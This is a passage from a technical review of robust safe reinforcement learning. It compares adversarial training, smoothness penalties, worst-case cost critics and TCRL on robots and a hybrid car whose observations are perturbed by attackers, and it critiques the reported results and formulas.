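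*Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a failure of this kind on a real robot arm that had to move a green pepper to a pan in a toy kitchen. A policy trained on human demonstrations proposed plans, a world model predicted the resulting images, and a vision-language model selected the safest suitable plan. When the researchers added objects that were not in the world model's training data, such as a kettle and a pressure cooker, the objects warped or vanished in the predicted images. In one case, an obstacle vanished from the predictions, and the system selected a plan that would make the arm hit it.

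Their remedy works on each new image:

1. The world model predicts the result of a familiar plan, and a vision-language model looks for objects that vanish or distort within a few frames.
2. An image editor removes those objects and fills in the gaps.
3. The world model predicts the results of the proposed plans from the edited image.
4. The software pastes the removed objects back into every predicted image, at the right depth.
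5. The vision-language model rejects any plan in which the arm appears to touch them.

Chen and colleagues ran ten trials with each method. The remedy raised the success rate from 20% to 70% and reduced collisions from four to one. The drop in collisions is encouraging but could easily be due to chance, since two equally safe methods would differ by at least that much in about 30% of such experiments. An alternative that rejected predictions for unfamiliar images also had one collision, but it didn't complete the task in any trial. The comparison includes no trials without the new objects, so it doesn't show how many of the original collisions those objects caused.

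The robot's policy had no cost budget either, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about constrained policies. *SafeDojo* (2026) does use a world model in constrained training. It trains a vision-language-action model using safety costs predicted by a video world model. If that world model erased an obstacle, the predicted cost would be too low, and training could reward an unsafe plan.

Pasting the objects back is essential for safety. In the kitchen, the pressure cooker was both a distractor and something the arm could hit. A policy that acted directly on the edited image would be unable to detect it.

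## Training against an observation attacker

PPO-Lagrangian sets its penalty weight from episodes with accurate observations, so training never penalises a policy for violations that only a wrong observation would cause. Adversarial training corrects this by having an attacker falsify the observations while the policy learns. The smoothness penalty instead keeps the observations accurate and penalises the policy for acting differently on similar ones. Liu and colleagues found adversarial training much safer. Fan and colleagues retested the released policies in 2026 with a different attack that allowed larger observation errors, and found the smoothness penalty safer.

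### The training loop

Liu and colleagues take the PPO-Lagrangian objective and replace the policy $\pi$ with $\pi\circ\nu$, the policy acting on the attacker's observations:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ V_r^{\pi\circ\nu} - \lambda\,(V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} - \kappa).$$

The attacker $\nu$ uses either the maximum-cost or the maximum-reward attack, and keeps to it for the whole training run. Each round of training has four steps:

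1. Run the policy for a batch of episodes while the attacker falsifies every observation within the current radius.
2. Update the policy and $\lambda$ with PPO-Lagrangian. The policy's inputs are the false observations, but the rewards and costs follow from the true states.
3. Retrain the critics $Q_r$ and $Q_c$, so that the attacker's next search takes account of the policy's latest behaviour.
4. Increase $\varepsilon$ by a fixed amount until it reaches its final value, which was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant.

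The radius starts small because a strong attacker can stop an untrained policy from exploring. If almost every action led to a violation, $\lambda$ would climb and the policy might learn to stand still.

The attacker must search for a new false observation at every training step, so the method takes a lot of computation. The car on Run needed 100 rounds of 40,000 steps, and the ant on Circle needed 800 rounds of 80,000, or 64 million steps. Training times ranged from 4 hours to 7 days. Liu and colleagues warn that the method may be too demanding for real robots and unstable on more complex tasks.

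In the speed-limit example, adversarial training would produce a safety margin. If the attacker always makes the sensor read 0.05 too low, a policy that holds the measured speed at 1.48 breaks the limit on every step, so $\lambda$ rises until the policy slows down. It can stop slowing once its measured speed is 1.43, because its true speed under attack is then 1.48. With an accurate sensor, it travels at 1.43 and earns about 3% less reward than it would at 1.48.

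The car on Run behaved similarly. After maximum-cost training, its clean reward was 506, compared with 561 for the undefended car. Under the maximum-cost attack, its reward rose to 553 and its cost stayed at zero. The attack still made the car speed up, but the car started from a lower speed and did not reach the limit.

### One attacker for both reward and cost

The objective has a single attacker, but the false observations that lower the reward most may not be the ones that raise the cost most. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) examines this problem for an adversary that disturbs the robot's dynamics. If the two worst cases differ, an adversary that minimises the weighted sum of reward and cost may produce neither, and the usual Lagrangian method no longer solves the original problem.

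An adversary that minimises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost can miss the safety problem completely, as the two-state robot from the formal model shows. The robot goes more readily when the report is A. If $\lambda$ is 1, the adversary always reports B, which lowers the reward but adds no violations. It starts to report B as A only when $\lambda$ exceeds 2, which takes the cost far over budget.

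Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the attack in advance, independently of $\lambda$. Their maximum-cost training is meant to keep the policy within budget under that attack, but it does not guarantee a minimum reward, since a different attack might lower the reward further. The safety guarantee still depends on the chosen attack being as harmful as the true worst case.

### How the smoothness penalty works

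Zhang and colleagues designed the smoothness penalty for ordinary reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues add it to PPO-Lagrangian and call the result SA-PPOL, where "SA" stands for "state-adversarial". For each true state $s$ in a batch, training minimises

$$\ell_{\text{PPOL}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|\nu(s))\big],$$

where $\ell_{\text{PPOL}}$ is the usual PPO-Lagrangian loss, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty and $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The maximum-action-difference attack supplies the false observation $\nu(s)$. Training treats the action distribution for the true state as a fixed target, so the penalty only pulls the action on the false observation towards the action on the true one.

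In the earlier throttle example, a sensor error of 0.05 gives a divergence of 0.5. The same error gives a divergence of 0.125 if the policy responds half as strongly to its speed reading.

However, a weaker response does little against a lasting error, because smoothness alone doesn't create a margin below the limit. In the control-loop example, a sensor that always reads 0.05 too low takes the true speed to 1.53, no matter how small a fraction $k$ of the measured gap the policy corrects at each step. Reducing $k$ from 0.2 to 0.05 delays the first violation from the third step to about the tenth, but the robot still exceeds the limit for the rest of a 300-step episode.

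The other limitation is that the training episodes contain no attack, so $\lambda$ still depends on the clean cost, and the policy isn't trained on the states that an attack would lead it into. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* makes the same criticism of penalties in ordinary reinforcement learning.

There is a theoretical reason to expect some protection. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct a constant in Zhang and colleagues' original bound and replace its maximum over states with an average. Their bound is about lost reward, but the argument works for any bounded signal. For cost, it becomes

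$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} - V_c^{\pi} \;\le\; \frac{2C_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\,\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))\big)\Big],$$

where $C_m$ is the largest cost in one step, $D_{\text{TV}}$ is total variation, and the average covers the states that the policy visits with accurate observations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C_m = 1$ and an average total variation of 0.05, the limit is 1,000, ten times the largest possible discounted cost. The average would have to fall to 0.00025 before the formula guaranteed an increase of at most 5. Like the earlier bounds, this one shows that smoothness helps but is too loose to certify a realistic policy.

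Designers normally find $\beta$ by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead treat robustness as a constraint and adjust $\beta$ during training, as PPO-Lagrangian does with its weight on cost. They raise $\beta$ while the policy's worst-case reward is too low and reduce it once that reward is high enough. In a constrained task, a designer would need a similar rule for the worst-case cost.

### Costs at the training radius

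Liu and colleagues compared seven training methods: ordinary training, two forms of adversarial training, training with uniform random noise added to the observations, and training with three smoothness penalties, which took $\nu(s)$ from different attacks. They trained policies with five random seeds per method and ran 50 test episodes per policy and attack. The table gives the average episode cost under the maximum-cost attack, then under the maximum-reward attack. The cost budget was 5.

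| Training | Car, Run | Drone, Run | Ant, Run | Car, Circle | Drone, Circle | Ant, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 184 / 184 | 79 / 79 | 66 / 121 | 39 / 89 | 24 / 20 | 67 / 81 |
| Random noise | 184 / 184 | 0.04 / 33 | 55 / 81 | 71 / 95 | 13 / 23 | 36 / 55 |
| Smoothness, action difference | 14 / 12 | 52 / 43 | 71 / 123 | 126 / 94 | 73 / 20 | 76 / 82 |
| Smoothness, maximum cost | 3.3 / 2.7 | 23 / 21 | 34 / 39 | 91 / 88 | 55 / 37 | failed |
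| Smoothness, maximum reward | 26 / 24 | failed | failed | 99 / 84 | 52 / 52 | failed |
| Adversarial, maximum cost | 0.0 / 0.02 | 3.0 / 13 | 2.2 / 5.3 | 1.4 / 9.0 | 0.9 / 11 | 1.9 / 9.0 |
| Adversarial, maximum reward | 0.02 / 0.04 | 3.6 / 6.6 | 1.0 / 1.6 | 2.2 / 1.7 | 6.8 / 2.4 | 5.7 / 3.0 |

Adversarial training reduced the cost by a large factor in almost every case. For the car on Circle, training against the maximum-cost attack lowered the cost under that attack from 38.6 to 1.4. With the three smoothness penalties, the same car had costs between 91 and 126, all higher than with no defence.

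Training against one attack gave less protection against others. Policies trained on the maximum-cost attack stayed within the cost limit under that attack, but exceeded it under the maximum-reward attack in five of the six tasks. Policies trained on the maximum-reward attack exceeded the limit in three of their twelve tests. The drone on Circle also exceeded it under the simple action-difference attack, with a cost of 7.6 after maximum-cost training and 12.3 after maximum-reward training. These overruns were much smaller than those of the undefended policies.

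Random-noise training protected mainly against random noise. Under noise within the same radius, it reduced the car's cost from the undefended level of 16.7 to 1.0 on Run, and from 29.6 to 2.1 on Circle. But on Run, either critic-based attack still made the car exceed its limits on almost every step. On Circle, the cost under the action-difference attack rose from 4.9 to 104. Random errors partly cancel, as in the control-loop example, so a policy can cope with them with only a small margin.

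The basic smoothness penalty helped the car and the drone on Run. In the other four tasks, the cost under the maximum-cost attack was higher than with no defence, and the cost under the maximum-reward attack was almost unchanged. One explanation is that the penalty protected the robots' ability to do the task, and a car that still follows the circle well also keeps driving out of the safe strip. Under the maximum-reward attack on Circle, the undefended car earned a reward of 296, while the car trained with the penalty earned 469, more than the 436 it earned without an attack.

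Adversarial training also helped FOCOPS. Liu and colleagues tested this combination only on the car, where costs under the two critic-based attacks fell from 25–49 to 0.5–1.6. They left methods that reuse old data, such as SAC-Lagrangian, for later work.

### The loss of clean reward

The extra safety reduced the reward even when nobody attacked the robot. These are the average clean rewards:

| Training | Car, Run | Drone, Run | Ant, Run | Car, Circle | Drone, Circle | Ant, Circle |
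|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 561 | 346 | 703 | 447 | 707 | 187 |
| Random noise | 557 | 343 | 698 | 430 | 729 | 140 |
| Smoothness, action difference | 534 | 339 | 700 | 436 | 600 | 198 |
| Smoothness, maximum cost | 552 | 223 | 383 | 439 | 480 | 0.7 |
| Smoothness, maximum reward | 549 | 0.3 | 114 | 420 | 336 | 0.6 |
| Adversarial, maximum cost | 506 | 263 | 615 | 270 | 310 | 122 |
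| Adversarial, maximum reward | 498 | 226 | 596 | 275 | 358 | 123 |

Adversarial training reduced the robots' reward by 10% to 35% on Run and by 34% to 56% on Circle. With maximum-cost training, the car's reward on Circle fell from 447 to 270. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, since a robot that has to stay within its cost budget under every allowed error must keep further from its limits. The experiments do not show how much of the loss a better training method could recover.

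The FOCOPS car's reward on Circle barely changed, from 304 before maximum-reward training to 306 after. The undefended FOCOPS car had been much more cautious than the PPO-Lagrangian car, which earned 447, so it had less reward to lose.

### Why some smoothness penalties stopped the robots learning

Liu and colleagues count training as failed if the clean reward is below 30% of the undefended policy's. Training failed with the maximum-reward penalty for the drone on Run, the ant on Run and the ant on Circle, and with the maximum-cost penalty for the ant on Circle. In three of these four cases, the robot had almost no reward and zero cost, so it was safe only because it hardly did anything. The ant on Run kept 16% of the undefended policy's reward, but its clean cost of 6.6 was above the cost limit.

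This happens because the maximum-reward attack looks for a nearby observation on which the policy takes a more rewarding action, and the penalty then moves that action towards the less rewarding one for the true state. Suppose a robot has learned to accelerate strongly at one speed reading but only weakly at a neighbouring one. The attack finds the strong acceleration, and the penalty weakens it. Over many states, this can undo what the robot has learned about earning reward. The maximum-cost penalty can have the same effect in tempting problems, where high-cost actions often earn high rewards too.

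The 30% threshold misses some weaker failures. The ant on Run with the maximum-cost penalty passes with an average reward of 383, but the standard deviation is 257, which suggests that some seeds learned the task and others did not. Its clean cost was 5.7, again over budget.

Adversarial training avoids the conflict because its loss has no term that trains the policy to copy its action for the true state. If a false observation leads to a high-reward but unsafe action, the policy incurs the cost and learns from it.

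### A hybrid car with uncertain battery readings

*Constrained Optimal Fuel Consumption of HEV* (Yan and Sun, 2024) applied the same seven methods to a simulated Toyota hybrid car on a standard 10.93 km driving cycle. The policy observed the battery charge and the speed, and chose the engine power. Its reward was the negative of the fuel used, in grams. The cost did measure safety, since it added up how far the battery charge went outside an allowed range.

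They trained with four seeds and a perturbation radius of 0.015:

| Training | Fuel used, no attack | Cost, no attack | Cost, maximum-cost attack | Cost, maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 334 g | 3.8 | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| Random noise | 345 g | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Smoothness, action difference | 324 g | 30.1 | 33.8 | 43.8 |
| Smoothness, maximum cost | 316 g | 23.8 | 26.0 | 35.3 |
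| Smoothness, maximum reward | 1,114 g | 201 | 202 | 203 |
| Adversarial, maximum cost | 342 g | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| Adversarial, maximum reward | 341 g | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Adversarial training again gave low costs, and policies from maximum-reward training used only 2% more fuel than those from ordinary training. Policies trained with random noise had slightly lower costs than those from maximum-cost training, with and without an attack, but used slightly more fuel. Noise may have been a better substitute for an attacker here than on the robots because an attacker has only two readings to falsify, and so less scope to combine many small errors.

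The smoothness-penalty policies had high costs even with accurate readings, so their problem was not mainly a lack of robustness. Yan and Sun conclude that every method except the maximum-reward penalty solved the problem, but two of those methods had costs six to eight times that of ordinary training when readings were accurate. The policies from these two methods also used the least fuel, probably because they ran the battery outside its allowed range, which the cost is meant to prevent.

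### The 2026 retest

Fan and colleagues tested the policies that Liu and colleagues had released, using their own demonstration-based attack. The attack had no access to the policies' parameters or critics. For each policy, they built the attacker's models from 20 recorded episodes and then ran 50 test episodes of up to 300 steps. The table gives the average cost at $\varepsilon = 0.10$:

| Training | Car, Circle | Drone, Circle | Drone, Run |
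|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Adversarial, maximum cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial, maximum reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Smoothness, action difference | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothness, maximum cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothness, maximum reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded, almost no clean reward |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the smoothness penalty reduces the attack's cost, while adversarial training gives inconsistent protection. Adversarial training reduced the car's cost by only about a third, and the drone on Run had a higher cost with it than with no defence. Every smoothness penalty reduced the cost in every task where the policy worked, and the maximum-cost version nearly eliminated it in two of the three tasks.

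The adversarially trained policies resisted random noise. On Circle, under noise of the same radius, the car's cost was between 0.1 and 15 for the policies trained with attacks or noise, and 48 for the undefended policy.

### Why adversarial training did worse in the retest

The retest used an error radius of 0.10, which is twice the radius that the car policies were trained to withstand and four times that for the drone. In the speed example, a policy trained for errors of 0.05 holds the measured speed at 1.43, which prevents violations for errors up to 0.05. An error of 0.10 takes its true speed to 1.53 and makes every step a violation. Fan and colleagues also ran attacks at 0.05, which would be a fair test of the car's training, but their table of costs covers only 0.10.

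The drone's episodes on Run were also longer, lasting up to 300 steps compared with 100 in the original tests, so the total costs are not directly comparable. After maximum-cost training, the drone's cost of 108 was about 36% of the maximum possible, while its cost of 13 in the original test was 13%. The longer episodes therefore explain only part of the increase.

The retest also does not show that adversarial training made the drone more vulnerable. The undefended drone's cost of 65.6 is a poor baseline, because random noise had done that drone about twice as much harm. The attacker's models evidently imitated the undefended drone badly. They may have imitated the adversarially trained drones better, in which case the comparison reflects how well the models imitated each drone as well as how well each drone was defended.

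Xu and colleagues argue that training against a specific attack may also leave other weaknesses, and they propose a method that estimates the worst-case cost without an explicit attacker. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that policies retrained against a particular adversary were robust only to that adversary and did badly even under random perturbations. The adversarially trained constrained policies performed much better under noise, so this concern applies to them only in part.

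### How far to trust the smoothness penalty's low costs

A larger radius cannot explain why the smoothness penalty did so well. Any false observation allowed at a radius of 0.05 is also allowed at 0.10, so the true worst-case cost cannot fall as the radius grows. Yet for the car on Circle with the maximum-cost penalty, Liu and colleagues measured a cost of 91 at 0.05, and Fan and colleagues measured 0.8 at 0.10.

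The retest used only one released policy for each combination of task and training method, but the original results make it doubtful that an unusually good seed explains the result for this car. The five original seeds had an average cost of 91 with a standard deviation of 17, so none of them can have averaged below about 57. If the released policy was one of those five, the maximum-cost attack could still cause it an average cost of at least about 57, and the retest's attack missed most of the danger.

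When Fan and colleagues gave their attack access to this policy's gradients, the cost rose from 0.8 to 7.5. The policy does resist this attack, since the same kind of attack caused a cost of 101 for the undefended car. But 7.5 exceeds the training budget of 5, and even with gradient access the attack did not use the policy's cost critic. Running the maximum-cost attack on the released policy at both radii would show how well the policy resists that attack.

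The drone's result on Run could still be due to a good seed. The original cost under the maximum-cost attack averaged 23 with a standard deviation of 17, so one seed could have had almost no cost. The drone may also have been safer because it flew more slowly. Fan and colleagues report a clean reward of 553 alongside the lower attack costs, compared with 1,137 for the undefended drone. Reward on Run mostly measures distance, so a drone that earns half as much has probably stayed well below its speed limit. Lower speed cannot be the whole explanation, because the adversarially trained drones had also lost reward in the original tests.

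The retest may also understate the costs of some adversarially trained policies. On three of the nine policies trained with attacks or noise, Fan and colleagues caused more cost at every radius when they built the attack from recordings of an undefended policy instead of recordings of the target. For both kinds of defence, the retest therefore measures the cost that one attacker caused, and a better-informed attacker could cause more.

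Together, the two sets of results support using adversarial training to defend against attacks like those used in training, at the same radius. They give little reason to expect protection at larger radii. The smoothness penalty's results depend much more on the attack than adversarial training's do, and its best scores come from the weaker test.

### Stronger smoothing early in an episode

An attacker may want a robot to do something specific that neither lowers its reward nor resembles the attacks used in training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024; published at ICLR 2026) studies attacks that push a policy towards behaviour the attacker chooses. The paper describes the attacker's aim with a separate reward function. If that function is the safety cost, the attack becomes a maximum-cost attack, so the analysis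 also applies to constrained policies.

Let $\Delta$ be the increase in the attacker's expected discounted reward, and $\bar R$ the largest reward it can receive in one step. They prove that

$$\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\bar R}\right)^2 \le \sum_{t}\frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\nu(s_t))\big]\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the smoothness penalty, weighted by $\gamma^t$, which shrinks as the episode goes on. In the throttle example, the divergence is 0.5 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of 1 per violation, the bound on the increase is 100, the largest discounted cost possible. Lowering the bound to 10 would require a policy that responds a tenth as strongly to its speed reading. The bound is again too loose to be a practical guarantee, but unlike a defence against one chosen attack, it holds whatever the attacker's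 goal.

Yamabe and colleagues use the same weights in training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a change of action counts about 37% as much at step 100 as at the start, and about 5% as much at step 300. The policy can then respond more freely late in the episode, which should help it do its task. This may be a mistake for a constrained robot, because one that circles near a boundary can be just as close to a violation at step 300 as at step 10. The weights suit a discounted cost, but an operator would normally care about all violations equally.

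The tests of the method used simulated robot-arm tasks in which the attacker tried to make the arm do the opposite of what it had learned, such as opening a window instead of closing it. The attacker could perturb the standardised observations within a radius of 0.3. In the window-closing test, the attacker's best reward was 4,505 against an undefended policy and 4,270 against an adversarially trained one, but only 485 with uniform smoothing and 482 with time-discounted smoothing. The adversarial training had used attacks that lower the policy's reward, so it had not prepared the policy for this attacker.

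Time-discounted smoothing gave a higher clean reward than uniform smoothing in all ten tasks, by 28.2% on average. Two tasks account for most of that average, and the median gain was about 13%. Yamabe and colleagues describe the robustness of the two methods as comparable, which holds in nine of the ten tasks. In the drawer-closing task, time-discounted smoothing nearly doubled the clean reward but lost all protection, and the attacker's best reward was 4,860, compared with 4 under uniform smoothing.

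These experiments support the retest's finding that smoothing can protect against unanticipated attacks. However, none of them measured a safety cost, so they do not show that smoothing keeps a constrained policy within its cost limit. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) has the same limitation, since it explicitly excludes cost constraints and considers only attackers that lower the reward. In Liu and colleagues' tests, defending the reward was not enough to control the cost. With the basic smoothness penalty, the ant kept its reward on Run under the maximum-reward attack, but its cost reached 123.

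## Worst-case cost estimates, certified bounds and safety margins

Adversarial training and smoothness penalties rely on a chosen attack to supply false observations during training, so a different attack may still succeed. Other defences try to limit the damage from every error within the perturbation radius. One trains a critic to estimate the highest cost such an error could cause. A certificate instead proves that no such error leads to a violation. The simplest defence keeps the robot further from its limits.

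### A critic for the highest possible cost

An ordinary cost critic assumes that the policy will receive accurate observations from the next step onwards. A worst-case cost critic assumes that the policy will always take the costliest action that some observation within $\varepsilon$ could produce. For a deterministic policy, the actions available to an attacker in true state $s$ are

$$\Omega(s) = \{\pi(\tilde s) : \tilde s \in B(s)\},$$

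and the worst-case critic $\bar Q_c$ solves

$$\bar Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'\in\Omega(s')} \bar Q_c(s',a')\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the Bellman operator for this critic, and it converges in the same way as the worst-case equation in the formal model.

In the example of the robot on a line, this critic detects the danger that the ordinary critic missed. The robot moves one place towards 0, its readings can be wrong by up to 2, and each step that ends more than 1 from 0 costs 1. At position 2, a reading of 0 keeps the robot where it is, which costs 100 in total with $\gamma = 0.99$. At position 1, a reading of −1 sends it to 2, so the worst cost is again 100. At position 0, the worst cost is therefore $0.99 \times 100 = 99$, which is exactly the cost that the best attacker can cause.

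During training, the worst-case cost replaces the ordinary cost in the constraint, so the penalty weight $\lambda$ rises whenever an observation error could push the policy above its cost limit, even if no error occurs.

### Bounding the policy's actions

$\Omega(s)$ is difficult to find because a network can receive infinitely many observations within $\varepsilon$. In practice, software calculates lower and upper bounds for each unit in one layer, then uses them to bound the next layer.

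Suppose a small network sets a robot's throttle from $x$, the measured speed minus a target speed. It has two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,1+2x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,1+x), \qquad \text{throttle} = h_2 - h_1.$$

If the true speed is on target and the sensor can be wrong by 0.05, $x$ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The first unit, $h_1$, then lies between 0.90 and 1.10, and the second, $h_2$, between 0.95 and 1.05. Subtracting the highest $h_1$ from the lowest $h_2$ gives −0.15, and subtracting the lowest $h_1$ from the highest $h_2$ gives 0.15.

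The true range is only −0.05 to 0.05, because $h_2 - h_1 = -x$. The interval method gives a range three times too wide because it combines a low $h_2$ with a high $h_1$, which would require $x$ to be −0.05 and 0.05 at once. If three successive layers each tripled the width, the final range would be 27 times too wide.

Loose bounds make the policy slower. If the throttle is the change in speed per step, this robot can travel at most 0.05 above its target, so a target of 1.45 is safe under a limit of 1.5. The interval bound puts this excess at up to 0.15, so only targets up to 1.35 would be certified as safe, and the robot would be about 7% slower. Tighter methods express each unit's bounds as linear functions of the input. They would give the exact answer here because both units stay above zero throughout the range, but they also become loose when units can switch on or off.

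Overestimating $\Omega$ errs on the side of safety, because adding actions to the set can raise the maximum cost but never lower it.

### WocaR-RL, the version for reward

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of critic for ordinary reinforcement learning in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*. Their method, WocaR-RL, estimates the lowest reward an attacker could force, so its operator takes a minimum over $\Omega$. They use linear bounds to calculate a slightly enlarged $\Omega$ and search it by gradient descent. The policy learns to choose actions with both a high worst-case reward and a high ordinary reward.

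The WocaR-RL paper illustrates the benefit of a worst-case critic with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. A smoothness penalty can ensure that a false observation changes the action only slightly, but beside the bomb a slight change is enough to reach it. The worst-case critic gives that route a low value because it could end at the bomb. WocaR-RL also includes a smoothness penalty, with more weight in states where the best and worst actions have very different values.

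WocaR-RL needs no extra episodes to train an attacker, and on three simulated walking and running tasks it used half the training steps of methods that need them. In the Atari game BankHeist, the strongest attack reduced an undefended agent's score from 1,308 to 102. Under that attack, WocaR-RL's agent scored 754 and an agent trained with a smoothness penalty scored 489. Without an attack, WocaR-RL's agent scored 1,220.

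Liang and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates with actual rewards under the strongest attack. The estimates and rewards followed the same trend during training but were on different scales, so the comparison doesn't show whether the estimates were true lower bounds. The theory guarantees a bound only for an exact solution of the equation, and the estimates of a neural network fitted to samples can be too high or too low.

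The samples may also lack the dangerous states that an attack would reach, which limits how accurate a worst-case critic can be. With accurate readings, the robot on a line never leaves 0, so its critic would have no data from positions 1 and 2, where the damage occurs.

### TCRL's constraints on cost and reward

TCRL applies the idea to constrained policies. It adds a worst-case cost critic to PPO-Lagrangian, along with two constraints on the reward sequence. Xu and colleagues combine them in one objective:

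$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ V_r^\pi - \lambda_{\text{cost}}(\bar V_c^\pi - \kappa) - \lambda_{\text{corr}}(C_{\text{corr}} - \epsilon_{\text{corr}}) - \lambda_{\text{ent}}(C_{\text{ent}} - \epsilon_{\text{ent}}).$$

Here $\bar V_c^\pi$ is the worst-case cost, and each constraint has its own weight $\lambda$.

$C_{\text{corr}}$ measures how strongly each reward correlates with earlier ones in a sliding window. Keeping it low should make it harder for an attacker to learn the reward function from past rewards. $C_{\text{ent}}$ limits how fast the entropy of recent rewards can change. The method calculates this entropy by sorting the rewards in the window into bins and measuring how evenly they are spread. If all ten rewards in a ten-reward window share one bin, the entropy is 0. If the next reward falls into a different bin, the entropy rises to about 0.33.

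The entropy constraint doesn't by itself keep the reward unpredictable, contrary to what Xu and colleagues say. A robot that earns the same reward at every step has a constant entropy of 0, which satisfies the constraint. The attacker in their experiments also uses the policy's critics, so it doesn't need to predict rewards from their history.

### A maximum in the theory and a minimum in the training target

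The paper's Bellman operator takes a maximum over $\Omega$, as a worst-case cost requires. The printed training target for the critic is different:

$$\underline{c}_t = c_t + \gamma \min_{a'\in\Omega(s_{t+1})} \underline{Q}_c(s_{t+1},a').$$

This minimum gives the *lowest* cost that false observations could produce. If an attacker can choose between an action with a future cost of 0 and one with a future cost of 10, the correct target adds 9.9 (with $\gamma = 0.99$), but the printed one adds nothing. A critic trained on the printed target would estimate costs as if every future observation error helped the robot stay safe, so the resulting constraint could be weaker than the ordinary one.

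The minimum probably comes from WocaR-RL, where it is correct. The appendix proof also uses a minimum and writes $R$, for reward, in place of the cost. It then states that enlarging $\Omega$ gives a lower bound, which is true for a minimum over rewards but wrong for a maximum over costs. The convergence theorem still holds, since the same proof works with a maximum. The shorter version that Xu and colleagues published at the AAMAS conference in 2026 has the same mismatch.

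The experiments may well have used the maximum, because the pseudocode selects the worst action for the next state. When Xu and colleagues removed the cost component, the cost under attack rose by 2.4 to 26 across the four tasks. The component therefore seems useful, but they describe the change as removing the explicit penalty for unsafe behaviour, so the comparison may show only that having some cost penalty helps. Confirming which formula they ran would require the code.

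### Errors that grow over time

Real errors often change gradually. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) studied attackers whose errors can change only slightly between consecutive steps. This limit gives the attacker fewer options, but the attacks still harmed policies trained with existing robust methods.

In TCRL, the limit on the change itself grows. If $p_t$ is the error at step $t$, then

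$$\|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar\epsilon_t, \qquad \bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\|,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues give the example of a laser that slowly brightens until a car's camera mistakes the glare for a lane marking.

Without another limit, these errors soon grow large. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, the first allowed change is 0.01, and the attacker always pushes in the same direction. The error passes 0.05 on the fourth step, reaches 0.36 on the tenth and 1.76 on the fifteenth. A speed reading that is wrong by 1.76 is useless to a robot with a speed limit of 1.5. A memoryless policy could stay safe only if it hardly relied on the reading.

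The paper is inconsistent about whether a fixed radius also limits each error. Its appendix allows a false observation anywhere within the growing distance $\bar\epsilon_t$ of the true one, but its description of the experiments gives all attackers the same fixed radius. With a fixed radius $\varepsilon$, two consecutive errors cannot differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ in any coordinate, so once $\bar\epsilon_t$ reaches $2\varepsilon$, the link between steps no longer restricts the attacker. The worst-case critic already covers an attacker with a fixed radius, but it doesn't cover one whose radius grows, because the critic's action set assumes a fixed $\varepsilon$.

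### TCRL's results

Xu and colleagues tested a ball and a car on Circle and Run, with 10 random seeds and 50 episodes per result. They compared TCRL with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian, training with random noise, and adversarial training against the maximum-cost attack. Their own attacker, Worst-TC, links its errors over time and tries to lower the reward and raise the cost together. Each cell gives the average episode cost under the maximum-cost attack, then under Worst-TC:

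| Training | Ball, Circle | Ball, Run | Car, Circle | Car, Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76 / 75 | 11 / 242 | 26 / 2.7 | 282 / 31 |
| Random noise | 65 / 73 | 141 / 140 | 41 / 38 | 59 / 35 |
| Adversarial, maximum cost | 8.6 / 25 | 4.6 / 29 | 2.7 / 2.8 | 0.44 / 0.36 |
| TCRL | 15.6 / 3.8 | 6.6 / 1.6 | 7.6 / 2.4 | 0.72 / 0.18 |

TCRL had the lowest cost under Worst-TC in all four tasks. Without an attack, its cost was zero in every task and its reward was 7% to 17% lower than with ordinary training.

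The paper's headline figure is a cost reduction of up to 190.77 times. It comes from the car on Run, where the cost was 34.52 after random-noise training and 0.18 with TCRL. The difference, 34.34, is about 191 times 0.18 and amounts to a 99.5% reduction. The multiple is so large mainly because 0.18 is close to zero. The standard deviation of that cost is 0.26, and at a cost one standard deviation higher, 0.44, the multiple would be about 77. Adversarial training, the best competing method, had a cost of 0.36 in this test, so TCRL's advantage over it was less than one violation in five episodes.

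The cost under Worst-TC is also below the worst case. For the ordinary car, the maximum-cost attack caused about nine times as much cost as Worst-TC on both tasks. On Run, even random noise caused more cost than Worst-TC (55 compared with 31). This is probably because Worst-TC gives cost less weight than reward, and lowering the reward in a tempting problem often makes the robot safer.

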